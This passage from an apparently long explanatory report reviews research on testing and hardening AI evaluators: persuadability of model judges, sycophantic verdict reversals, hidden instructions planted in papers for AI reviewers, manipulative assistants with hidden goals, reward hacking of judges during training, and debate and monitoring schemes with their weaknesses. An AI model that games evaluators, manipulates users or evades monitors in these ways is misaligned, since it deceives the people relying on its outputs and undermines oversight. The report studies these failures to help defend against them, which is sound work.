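Suppose the university takes 200 files that its expert panel rejected and pays a consultant a bonus for each one that gets accepted. The consultant may rewrite the essays and reorder the activities but may not invent anything. The evaluator accepts 8 of the original files (4%) and 70 of the rewritten ones (35%). Human readers, who don't know which version they have, accept 20 of the originals (10%) and 44 of the rewritten ones (22%). Putting these rates into the earlier break-even formula shows that the evaluator makes fewer wrong acceptances than the readers until about 32% of weak applicants submit rewritten files.

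The tester should also run some unchanged files twice, because a language model may give different verdicts on the same file. The expert panel should review a sample of the rewritten files, because a good rewrite sometimes brings out a real strength that the applicant had obscured, and accepting the file may then be right. The result is still likely to be an underestimate, because a real applicant may try harder than the consultant or have more attempts.

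In a two-sided dispute, the same test measures persuadability, or how much an evaluator's verdict depends on who argues a side when the merits are fixed. The test needs no reference verdict, so it works even on cases where experts disagree about the answer.

### Fifteen appeals and four advocates

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) ran this test on hard legal questions. They chose 15 appeals in which judges had dissented, five each from the US Courts of Appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. The dissents show that competent lawyers disagreed, so both sides had something to argue.

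The language models GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, with instructions to be as convincing as possible while staying faithful to the facts. For half of the arguments, the advocate also saw a summary of the points made in the real case. Each advocate wrote 300 arguments, for a total of 1,200.

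The evaluators were 20 configurations of language models that varied in size and in how much reasoning they did before answering. Each trial paired arguments from two different advocates, who were randomly assigned to opposite sides of a randomly chosen case so that no advocate had an advantage on the merits. All the evaluators received the same pairs and together gave about 24,000 verdicts.

For any two advocates, Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as

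p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of cases each advocate won against the other and n is the number of trials between them. If one wins 75 of 100 trials, p is |75 − 25| / 200, or 0.25. A score of 0 means that they won equally often, and 0.5 means that one of them always won. Adding 0.5 to the score gives the stronger advocate's win rate.

If the advocates swapped sides, at least a fraction 2p of the verdicts would change on average. When p is 0.25, at least half of the cases would go to the other party.

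Every evaluator could be swayed to some extent. Suttle and Lillis report that, averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and 71% of cases depending on the evaluator, though the highest score in their results, 0.2008, corresponds to 70%. In the widest mismatches, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of cases. The large commercial models were among the evaluators that were harder to sway, with averages of 60% to 63%, but the stronger advocate still won 66% to 79% of cases in their widest mismatches.

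The lowest scores probably overstate persuadability a little. Each pair of advocates met about 100 times under each condition, and chance alone would usually leave one slightly ahead. An evaluator that decided by coin toss would score about 0.04 on average rather than 0, which corresponds to a 54% win rate for the leading advocate.

A hearing would be pointless if no argument could move the judge, but it is hard to say how much persuadability is too much, and Suttle and Lillis do not propose a correct score. They also had no reference verdict, so they cannot tell whether the stronger advocates led the evaluators to better decisions. Still, people who cannot afford a good advocate have reason to worry when the same party with the same facts loses because the other side had a better one. In The Irish Times' *AI ‘judges’ can be ‘very persuadable’, study finds*, the researchers argue that anyone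 assessing a legal decision tool should measure its persuadability and disclose the result.

### Independent, or unable to tell the difference

A low score can mean that an evaluator forms its own view of a case and sticks to it. It can also mean that the evaluator cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one, so both advocates win about equally often. A buyer would want the first kind of evaluator and should reject the second, but cannot distinguish them using p alone.

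Suttle and Lillis separated them in three ways. They first checked whether each evaluator consistently favoured one party in a given case, whoever argued for it. An evaluator with its own view should often do so. When advocates had seen only the facts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a statistically significant preference in 13 of the 15 cases, while GPT-5 nano, a small model, had one in only eight with minimal reasoning.

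The next test reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. This changed between 11% and 58% of the verdicts, depending on the evaluator. Three evaluators leaned significantly towards the first party and five towards the second, but many of the changes followed no consistent preference for either position.

In the third check, each evaluator decided a case from the facts alone and then decided it again after reading one of GPT-5.1's arguments for the party it had ruled against. The evaluator doesn't have to compare arguments here, so one that lacks a view of its own should change its decision easily.

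The table shows results for five of the evaluators. The first two columns come from trials in which the advocates had seen only the facts.

| Evaluator | Stronger advocate's average win rate | Win rate in widest mismatch | Verdicts changed by reversing the order | Verdicts changed by a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger reasoning budget | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% |
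| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek chat model | 69% | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Magistral Small | 61% | 72% | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% |

The last two columns show that a single argument for the other side changed more than four-fifths of the verdicts from each of the two small models, Magistral Small and GPT-5 nano, and that reversing the order changed more than half of GPT-5 nano's. The average win rate misses this, making Magistral Small look as independent as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 nano look better than either. DeepSeek's model was fairly steady when the order changed, so it could apparently tell the advocates apart, but it sided with the better one far too readily to be an independent judge.

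Some of the changes after a reversal may be ordinary instability. When Suttle and Lillis repeatedly gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the facts of a case without any arguments, it returned its most common verdict 92% of the time at its larger reasoning budget. At that rate, two runs on the same case would give different verdicts between 8% and 15% of the time, so the 11% of its verdicts that changed after a reversal may not be due to order at all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 97% consistent without arguments, so the 18% of its verdicts that changed are harder to attribute to instability.

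In the one-sided test, Suttle and Lillis expected evaluators to change fewer verdicts when they could see their own earlier decisions. GPT-5.1 did, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 55% of its verdicts when the argument arrived as a reply to its decision, compared with 11% when it read the argument alone. Suttle and Lillis attribute this increase to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the person they are talking to. An institution that lets people contest a verdict in the same conversation should test that situation separately, because a good score on the two-sided test doesn't ensure a good result there.

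### Better law or better rhetoric

The evaluator's persuadability would be hard to defend if stronger advocates won by writing more smoothly, but less troubling if they won by finding good legal points the evaluator had missed.

Suttle and Lillis had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against a copy of itself before four evaluators. One copy had read a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, and the other had read only the facts. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Only one of these results was statistically significant on its own, but if the copies were equally good, the better-informed one would come out ahead in all eight only about once in 256 tries. The summary helped GPT-4o more, as we would expect if GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, had been missing legal points.

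The evaluators were also more persuadable on American cases than on Irish ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. Language models contain more information about American law, which could explain the difference if they need legal knowledge to recognise a good argument. However, there were only five cases from each country, so a few unusual appeals could produce the same pattern.

Other evidence suggests that the evaluators respond to something besides legal quality. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the evaluators did, but neither ranked GPT-4o last, where the evaluators consistently placed it. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, a kappa of 0.12, so their rankings are a weak standard. Some evaluators also responded to the number of points in an argument, but Gemini 3 Pro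 favoured advocates who made fewer points and the Qwen models favoured those who made more. Suttle and Lillis conclude that legal content plays some part, but they cannot say how large.

### Simulated justices that rarely objected

Suttle and Lillis's advocates behaved properly, but *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues at Princeton and Stanford, 2026) examines what happens when an advocate does not. The researchers built simulators in which a language model plays a named US Supreme Court justice and asks a lawyer the next question. They wanted to help lawyers rehearse, particularly those who can't afford to hire former judges for a practice hearing.

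One study tested simulators of justices on real transcripts from 62 cases, with the lawyer's last statement changed. In the altered statements, the lawyer broke courtroom decorum, provoked the justice with political talking points, or switched to arguing for the other side. A real justice would be expected to challenge any of these. The best simulators challenged fewer than 40% of the breaches of decorum and fewer than 10% of the provocations and changes of side.

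The best simulators caught more than 80% of the errors in seven of ten categories of faulty reasoning, so the failures above did not come from a general inability to follow an argument. They all struggled, however, with misused numbers and unrepresentative samples. Their questions were also more combative on average than those of real justices, so a buyer who judged a simulator by its stern tone would have missed the problem.

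Human reviewers would probably have missed the problem too. When they compared questions for realism, the best simulator scored 56% and the real justices scored 41%, counting ties as half. Although this does not show that the simulators were better, since real justices also make procedural remarks that look dull beside a pointed question, it shows that an evaluator can look convincing in ordinary use and still let serious misconduct pass.

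Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues suggest in *Facts & Fictions* that training on human preferences discourages models from disagreeing with the user. That would fit Claude Sonnet's readiness to drop its own decisions. However, the Princeton experiment measured questions, not verdicts. A judge who ignores a rude remark may still rule correctly, but an evaluator that misses a lawyer conceding the case could easily rule wrongly. The simulators also used models that are no longer the strongest, so newer ones may object more often.

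### Validation on the wrong data

Even if a seller proves that an evaluator agrees with human experts, the institution buying it won't know how it performs once people start shaping their inputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how wide the gap between measured agreement and performance on such inputs can be. Researchers who test chatbots' safeguards try to make the chatbots give harmful answers, and use evaluators to count how often this works. Earlier studies had found high agreement between such evaluators and people, but those studies mostly used ordinary answers, and attempts to get round a chatbot's safeguards can produce text that looks quite different.

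Four evaluators judged 6,642 answers produced in this kind of testing, which people had also labelled. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the evaluators' average accuracy was only slightly better than chance. Changing the pass mark did not fix this, because harmful and harmless answers got similar scores. Restricting the test to the 41 kinds of request that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy only to 70%.

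Accuracy would be higher if it were measured on everything the chatbots produced. To save on labelling, the researchers gave people only answers that another automatic evaluator had already flagged as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals that any evaluator would get right. People judged just 1,437 of the flagged answers, about 22%, to be harmful. However, whether an attack counts as a success depends on these flagged answers.

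The errors also changed the conclusions people would draw. In one comparison, the method that seemed most successful at getting harmful answers became the least successful after a correction for false alarms. It wasn't designed to exploit the evaluator, but it made so many attempts that it had many chances to find an answer the evaluator flagged by mistake.

Consulting several evaluators would not have solved the problem, because for some kinds of request their verdicts were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. A seller should therefore supply error rates on inputs that someone has shaped to sway the evaluator, along with fresh human verdicts on those inputs.

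Some researchers hid instructions to language models in papers they submitted for peer review, hoping for a favourable report. In 2025, the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning declared this scientific misconduct.

### People are persuadable too

None of this shows that human judges are harder to sway. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied how well AI persuades people, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In three of the four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, without being told which, and then rated it again.

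AI moved participants 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions, had helped choose the topics and could win up to £1,000. It moved them 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by less than 7 pence.

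The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, its 4.1-point lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who finds this partly reassuring. He argues that if AI persuades by offering more facts, then people are responding to evidence, and what can reasonably be claimed about the world limits what they can be persuaded of. But that limit depends on people recognising false claims, and these participants mostly could not. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants who heard more inaccurate claims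 were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

Judges have some protections that these participants lacked. The opposing lawyer can point out a false claim, a clerk can check it, and the judge usually has more than 14 minutes. Judges are also trained and must give reasons for their decisions. The participants were online volunteers reading text from a stranger, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test courtrooms or spoken argument. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about judges, but it gives no reason to assume they are immune to persuasion, especially when they decide on written submissions alone.

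Length limits are likely to help people, since they took away the AI's lead, but they may help learned evaluators less. The advocates in Suttle and Lillis's experiment all had a 300-word limit, and the stronger ones still won most of the time.

Most of the effect on participants' opinions wore off. When the researchers contacted them again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring for elections but offers little protection in a court or an admissions office, where someone decides soon after reading the argument and may not revisit the decision.

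Cheap AI advocates could either widen or narrow the gap between parties. An earlier version of the study, quoted by Techdirt, suggested that they could help public defenders and people who represent themselves. The researchers quoted by The Irish Times fear that whoever has the more powerful model will gain the advantage. The persuadability scores support both views. Most evaluators were least affected by the choice of advocate when Claude faced Gemini, which was about equally persuasive. If both parties had advocates that good, an evaluator's persuadability would do less damage, but it would still matter whenever one side could pay for a better one.

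### The missing comparison

The two studies don't show whether a judge is easier to sway than an evaluator, because one tested members of the public discussing politics at length and the other tested evaluators deciding legal appeals after reading 300 words. In the first, 48% of participants who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI. In the second, a one-sided argument changed between 7% and 19% of the large commercial evaluators' verdicts, and as many as 93% for one of the others.

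No study described here gives human judges and evaluators the same cases and arguments while varying only the advocate. Suttle and Lillis name senior lawyers and judges as the right comparison and note that this comparison would be expensive. The experiment in which federal judges decided an invented war crimes appeal came closest, but it varied the defendant's character and the precedent, not the quality of the advocacy.

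If stronger advocates win 60% of cases before human judges, a little under 200 decisions would usually be enough for the missing experiment to distinguish that rate from an even split. The 61 federal judges who decided which state's law applied to a car accident could have supplied that many by deciding three or four cases each. No judge should see the same case twice, so the researchers would have to compare verdicts across judges. They would need somewhat more decisions if judges differed widely in how easily they were swayed.

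## Making the evaluator harder to fool

Once an institution knows how often shaped files get past its evaluator, it can try to reduce that rate. The measures for doing so address different causes of wrong acceptances, and nearly all of them cost money or make the evaluator reject more good work.

### Splitting a long checklist

An evaluator with a long rubric often gives all its verdicts in one call to the model. Sharding splits the criteria among separate calls and combines the verdicts. Each call still receives the whole submission but judges only some of the criteria.

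Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026), in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, compared grading all criteria in one call to a language model with grading each criterion in a separate call. They used attempts to replicate AI research, and experts had graded each attempt criterion by criterion. With 116 criteria, Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.60 in the single call and 0.79 in separate calls. Giving the single call a higher limit on tokens (words or pieces of words) and telling it to work through the list step by step left kappa at 0.60. The limits still differed, because the single call could write at most 8,000 tokens, while each of the 116 separate calls could write up to 1,500.

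Akinwande and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. The chance that a call catches a failed criterion is

ρ × g(b/n) × h(n),

where *n* is the number of criteria in the call, *b* is its budget, and ρ is the chance that the evidence could reveal the failure at all. The function g rises with the budget per criterion, and h falls as the list gets longer. Raising the budget in step with the list keeps g constant, but h still falls. In a test on multiplication sums, a smaller model had 128 tokens for each sum. Its kappa was 0.84 with eight sums in a call and 0.62 with 32.

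A less expensive remedy than splitting sometimes works. When the model had a larger budget and was told to work through the same sums one at a time, it got them all right, even with 64 in a call. On legal documents with a moderate number of criteria, a single call did as well as splitting when the model had to fill in a table with a supporting quotation for each verdict. But with 116 criteria on the research task, the table gave a kappa of 0.57, compared with 0.74 for groups of four.

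Asking the evaluator whether it checked every criterion is less useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported leaving 73% and 84% of the criteria unchecked on two long rubrics. It reported checking all the criteria on the list of 116, but splitting that list still raised its kappa from 0.59 to 0.75.

Splitting the criteria across calls costs more because each call includes the submission again. Sonnet processed about 1.16 million tokens and reached a kappa of 0.73 with one criterion per call, compared with about 51,000 tokens and a kappa of 0.86 with 32 per call. An institution should therefore test several group sizes on files that experts have already graded. Splitting can also replace a more expensive model, since Sonnet with a split list agreed with the experts more closely than the stronger Opus 4.6 did in one call.

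Criteria that get little attention are also easier to exploit. On one research task, Opus 4.8 wrongly accepted 8% of the unmet criteria, but 30.3% when the same work was presented more favourably. When the list of criteria was split, it wrongly accepted only 4.2% with the same favourable presentation. This was the largest improvement among four tasks, where the average improvement was nine percentage points.

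Splitting helps little when the evaluator can already handle the list. On 22 questions about the reliability of clinical trials, it helped only the weakest of three models, and Opus 4.8 did slightly worse with splitting than in a single call with a larger budget. For software patches that the evaluator could judge one by one, favourable presentation raised the share of defective patches that passed from 12% to 44%, and splitting made no reliable difference.

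### Hearing the other side

Splitting makes the evaluator check each criterion, but it may still accept a misleading argument about one. This happened on legal work that practising lawyers had graded. The table shows the share of unmet criteria that two evaluators accepted as met.

| Set-up | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One call, no favourable presentation | 41% | 33% |
| One call, favourable presentation | 83% | 51% |
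| Split list, favourable presentation | 79% | 40% |
| Split list, majority of three sceptical evaluators | 71% | 37% |
| Split list, opposing advocate | 26% | 16% |

The opposing advocate is another call to the model, which argues that each criterion is unmet and says what is missing. The evaluator then reads both arguments and the document. The opposing advocate was the only defence in the table that brought over-acceptance below the level seen when there was no pressure. When Akinwande and colleagues had Sonnet's two sides reconcile their disagreements before the verdict, over-acceptance went back up to 75%.

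Adding an advocate also makes the evaluator reject more good work. Sonnet's rate of wrong rejections rose from under 2% with a single call to 24% with the advocate. If all mistakes count equally and every submission is shaped to win, the advocate reduces total mistakes only when fewer than about 72% of the criteria are actually met. On the research task without pressure, adding an advocate lowered Sonnet's kappa from 0.74 to 0.60. An institution that expects mostly honest, competent submissions should probably use the advocate only where a wrong acceptance would do the most harm.

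Repeated attempts weaken this defence too. In one test, the interested party learned after each of five rounds which criteria the evaluator still rejected. Opus accepted 55% of the unmet criteria at least once with splitting alone and 39% with an advocate, though no single submission got that many accepted. An institution that explains every rejection and allows unlimited resubmissions gives applicants the same help. To reduce this risk, it can limit the number of resubmissions while still explaining its rejections.

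All the evaluators in these tests were Claude models, and the evidence on persuasion comes from just 13 legal tasks.

### Why a lie might be harder to defend

The opposing advocate is a small version of debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 for supervising AI systems that know more than their judges. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and each is rewarded for convincing the judge. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one, because a liar must defend every claim the lie depends on, while the opponent has to expose only one.

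In a recursive debate, the first debater breaks a claim into smaller ones and the opponent chooses one to dispute. They repeat this with the disputed claim until the remaining disagreement is simple enough for the judge to check. If each claim has ten parts and the debate goes four levels deep, the full argument contains 10,000 small claims, but the judge checks only one. This makes lying a poor strategy for the first debater if the opponent can find the false part.

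However, the opponent may be unable to find the flaw in an argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, consider arguments with one false part that neither debater can feasibly identify. If an argument has 1,000 parts, an opponent who guesses has a one in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. The judge cannot reject every argument that the opponent says contains a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say that about a sound argument.

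In their solution, the first debater, called the prover, still breaks the claim into parts, but the opponent, called the estimator, now states how likely each part is to be true. The prover can then dispute an estimate as too high or too low. An estimator who knows only that one of 1,000 parts is false can rate each at 99.9%. Multiplying these gives the whole argument a 37% chance of being sound, so the argument fails even though nobody has found the false part. The prover doesn't know which part is false either, so it cannot gain by disputing an estimate.

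A sound argument with 1,000 equally necessary parts would also get 37% if the estimator could not tell it from the unsound one. The guarantee therefore depends on a stability assumption, roughly that an honest prover can find arguments whose conclusions hold despite small errors in the estimates. The debaters also need comparable computing power, and the judge must get the simplest claims right. It is hard to say how many arguments about a court ruling or a scholarship would meet these conditions.

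### What a critic adds to a weak judge

Experiments have mostly used much simpler debates. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles with known answers. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the answer and gave reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the strong model argued for its answer without a critic.

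The judge's overall score is the average of its separate scores on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approved everything would do badly. The last two columns of the table show how often the judge worked through the problem itself when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, points | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
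| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a critic to help a judge. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. This explanation is plausible but not established, because there were only five pairings and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two conditions.

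In the successful pairings, almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged. A second independent proposer arguing for the answer did not match the critic's benefit, at least on the programming problems. An institution can therefore start with a single independent critique, which is cheaper than a full debate. Before paying for one, it should compare the critic's verdicts with the evaluator's on cases that experts have already decided. If the critic is no more accurate, its critiques can do little to improve the evaluator's verdicts.

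Judge accuracy can make a useless form of oversight look good. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a judge who believes whatever an AI system says. If the system is usually truthful, the judge is usually right, although nobody is checking anything. They propose measuring the advantage that honesty gives:

ln(p_honest) − ln(p_dishonest),

where each *p* is the probability the judge gives to an answer after hearing the system argue for it. If the judge gives the true answer 0.8 when the system argues for it and the false answer 0.6 when the system argues for that instead, the advantage is 0.29. The credulous judge gives both answers a probability of 1, so the advantage is zero. In a small experiment with 100 school mathematics questions, debate gave honesty a larger advantage than any arrangement with only one AI arguing. Letting the judge question a single adviser made the judge easier to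 mislead.

### Training against a critic

A critic may be most useful when the evaluator is used to train another model, since a model in training has the most opportunities to find the evaluator's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using verdicts from a weaker, fixed judge. Without a critic, the model's score kept rising while its accuracy fell, as in other cases of overoptimisation. When the same model also learned to criticise its own solutions, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

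The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. In practice, keeping accuracy near its peak matters more than raising the peak, because without an answer key nobody can tell when to stop training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for the debate runs, which may explain some of the delay in the accuracy decline.

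The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room for a useful explanation. A critic rewarded for winning can learn to mislead the evaluator, so an institution that adds one should count how often its critiques change a correct verdict to a wrong one.

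### When the gap grows

In Engels's study of weaker systems overseeing stronger ones, overseers rated 400 Elo points below the system they oversaw succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate. Their success rates were 13.5% in Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0% in finding back doors planted in code, and 9.4% in a war game. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent would expect to score about 9%.

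These results are for chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a model stronger still. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check in the chain has to work. With two equally difficult checks, each would have to succeed about 72% of the time for the whole chain to succeed 51.7% of the time.

Oversight succeeds less often against stronger systems, so an unchanged evaluator can become easier to fool as the models used by applicants, lawyers and audited institutions improve. The results of a test of error under pressure therefore go out of date, and the institution should repeat the test when much stronger models become available.

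### Judges who already have an opinion

Real judges usually come to a case with an opinion. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. After two AI systems had argued opposite sides, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the right or the wrong answer at random, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage over the single adviser was clear for people with mainstream views, but for sceptics it was 4.7 points and could have been due to chance.

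Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose scientific topics that few people know about. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% (38 of 92 answers) to 57.6% (53 of 92), while a single adviser again brought no improvement. The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but the group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and its final score is not clearly better than guessing.

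Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. Before Carro and colleagues gave the models any artificial beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance, and that of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a debate that helps people will also help the evaluator.

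Persuasive style can cancel much of the benefit of debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate about who was guilty in a detective story. When one side argued in a manipulative style, verdicts shifted towards it by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study used only manipulations that had moved at least one of six language models in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. Still, the shift is about as large as the improvement that Rahman and colleagues found.

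People may also trust a capable system too much to check it properly. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) re-examined Bowman and colleagues' finding that people working with an unreliable assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone. On general-knowledge questions, much of the benefit could have come from people answering what they knew and accepting the assistant's answer to everything else. That strategy raises accuracy, but it doesn't catch the assistant's mistakes about things people don't know.

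In a new experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who could chat with a model and read its arguments for both answers scored 73%, while the model alone scored 75%. In a longer study, freelancers who researched a system's answers online became more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong. An institution could ask its reviewers to record their own verdict before they see the evaluator's. This would at least show how often reviewers change their minds to agree with the evaluator.

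### Retraining on discovered failures

An institution can also collect the files that fooled its evaluator, label them correctly and train the evaluator on them. This corrects known weaknesses but requires expert verdicts and access to the model. An institution that rents a general-purpose language model may only be able to revise the rubric or add examples.

Retraining may teach the evaluator to recognise only one person's methods. Suppose the university retrains its evaluator on half of the 70 rewritten files that the consultant got accepted, and it then rejects most of the other half. That is encouraging, but the same consultant wrote both halves, so the evaluator may still accept files rewritten by someone else. The Go programs learned to beat their old opponents after retraining but still lost to new ones. The university should therefore hire a different consultant to try to fool the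 new version. It should also measure the evaluator's ordinary error again, since the evaluator may now reject honest applicants who happen to write like the first consultant.

Developers training AI can update a reward model as new failures appear. Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely to keep working as models improve, because the critic improves along with the model it criticises. They did not compare the two methods, and developers could use both.

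### Panels of evaluators

A panel of evaluators should help if its members make different mistakes. If three evaluators were each wrong 10.45% of the time, independently of one another, their majority verdict would be wrong in only about 3% of cases. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best single evaluator was wrong 10.45% of the time and the best panel of three 10.39%. The top models shared most of their mistakes, so running three models instead of one brought almost no gain. Having models debate before giving a verdict made them slightly worse than the strongest member alone.

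A panel also helps less under pressure when its members make the same mistakes. In the legal test, a majority of three sceptical evaluators accepted 37% of unmet criteria, compared with 40% for the split list alone. All three were the same model reading the same one-sided argument, so a panel of different models might do better.

Carro and colleagues tested mixed panels and panels made up of copies of one model. They used instructions to give roughly half the models a correct initial belief and half a false one. Panel members discussed the case after the debate. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed different models and simulated backgrounds, but fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%, in panels of seven copies of one model. In panels of three copies, outnumbered members changed their answers 25.8% of the time when they were right and 17.7% of the time when they were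 wrong. This counts against the idea that the truth is easier to defend, though using instructions to create the beliefs may have affected how firmly the models held them.

Requiring three copies of the model to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. For people, accuracy was highest, at 65.3%, when they voted after the debate and confident members' votes counted for more. Discussion did not improve accuracy. An institution that uses a panel of models should therefore collect their verdicts separately, count them, and send split votes to a person instead of asking the models to reach a consensus.

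### Advisers that warn a person

A second model can also protect a human decision-maker. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make decisions about hiring, investments, business strategy and access to computer files while talking to an AI assistant. Some assistants had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired. For half of the participants, a second model read the conversation and privately warned them when it detected manipulation. It could not block anything, and the participant still made the decision.

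The manipulative assistants achieved their goal in 65.4% of conversations without an adviser and 30.4% with one. The adviser was a weaker model than the manipulator, so an institution may not need the best model available as its adviser.

False alarms reduced the success of honest assistants by 8.6 percentage points. If every bad outcome counts equally, the adviser does more good than harm once about a fifth of conversations are manipulative. Manipulation is probably that common in negotiations with a salesman's chatbot, but it may not be in conversations with a university's own software. The result was weakest on the hiring task, which most resembles admissions. The adviser reduced manipulation there by 19 points, which could have been chance, and often flagged honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the decision.

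An adviser is also a learned evaluator, and an interested party may find ways to avoid triggering it. It needs the same error-rate tests as the evaluator it supports.

### From code and logic to fairness

Much of the best evidence for critics comes from programs that pass or fail their tests and puzzles with one solution. Elasky and colleagues say they have not shown that their results carry over to tasks without a definite answer. A critic can show that a program is faulty by producing an input that crashes it, and the judge can confirm the crash. But a critic of an admissions decision may say that the committee gave too little weight to hardship, and the judge cannot confirm from the file how much weight is right.

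Sharding has also been tested on lawyers' grades and assessments of clinical trials, which are closer to fairness because both require professional judgment. The benefit was smaller there: Opus 4.8's kappa rose from 0.61 to 0.66 on the legal work and did not reliably improve on the clinical trials. Sharding should still help with long lists of factual questions, such as whether the committee read every reference or applied the same deadline to everyone. It may work badly for fairness criteria that depend on one another, because a low grade and a family illness can each look unimportant to an evaluator that considers them separately.

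Debate can also favour one side when a question has no right answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions and found that an AI judge's prior beliefs played a significant part in its verdicts. Debaters were also more persuasive when they argued for positions that matched their own beliefs. If both sides of a dispute about fairness use the same model, the side it favours may therefore start with an advantage. A judge with similar leanings would add to that advantage, and the contest could still look even.

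An institution can test whether a debate's verdict depends on who argues each side or on the judge's earlier opinion by having the debaters swap sides and by using judges with different views. If it depends on either, the debate has not settled the question, though it may still have brought out facts or objections that the people responsible for the decision ought to consider.

The university can also create a partial answer key by taking 100 decisions that its expert panel unanimously considers fair and planting a clear flaw in half of them, such as a stricter grade requirement for one of two matching applicants. It would then count how often the critic finds the flaw and how often the evaluator changes its verdict as a result. The 50 unchanged decisions matter just as much because they show how often the critic persuades the evaluator that a fair decision was unfair.

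## Putting the evaluator to use alongside people

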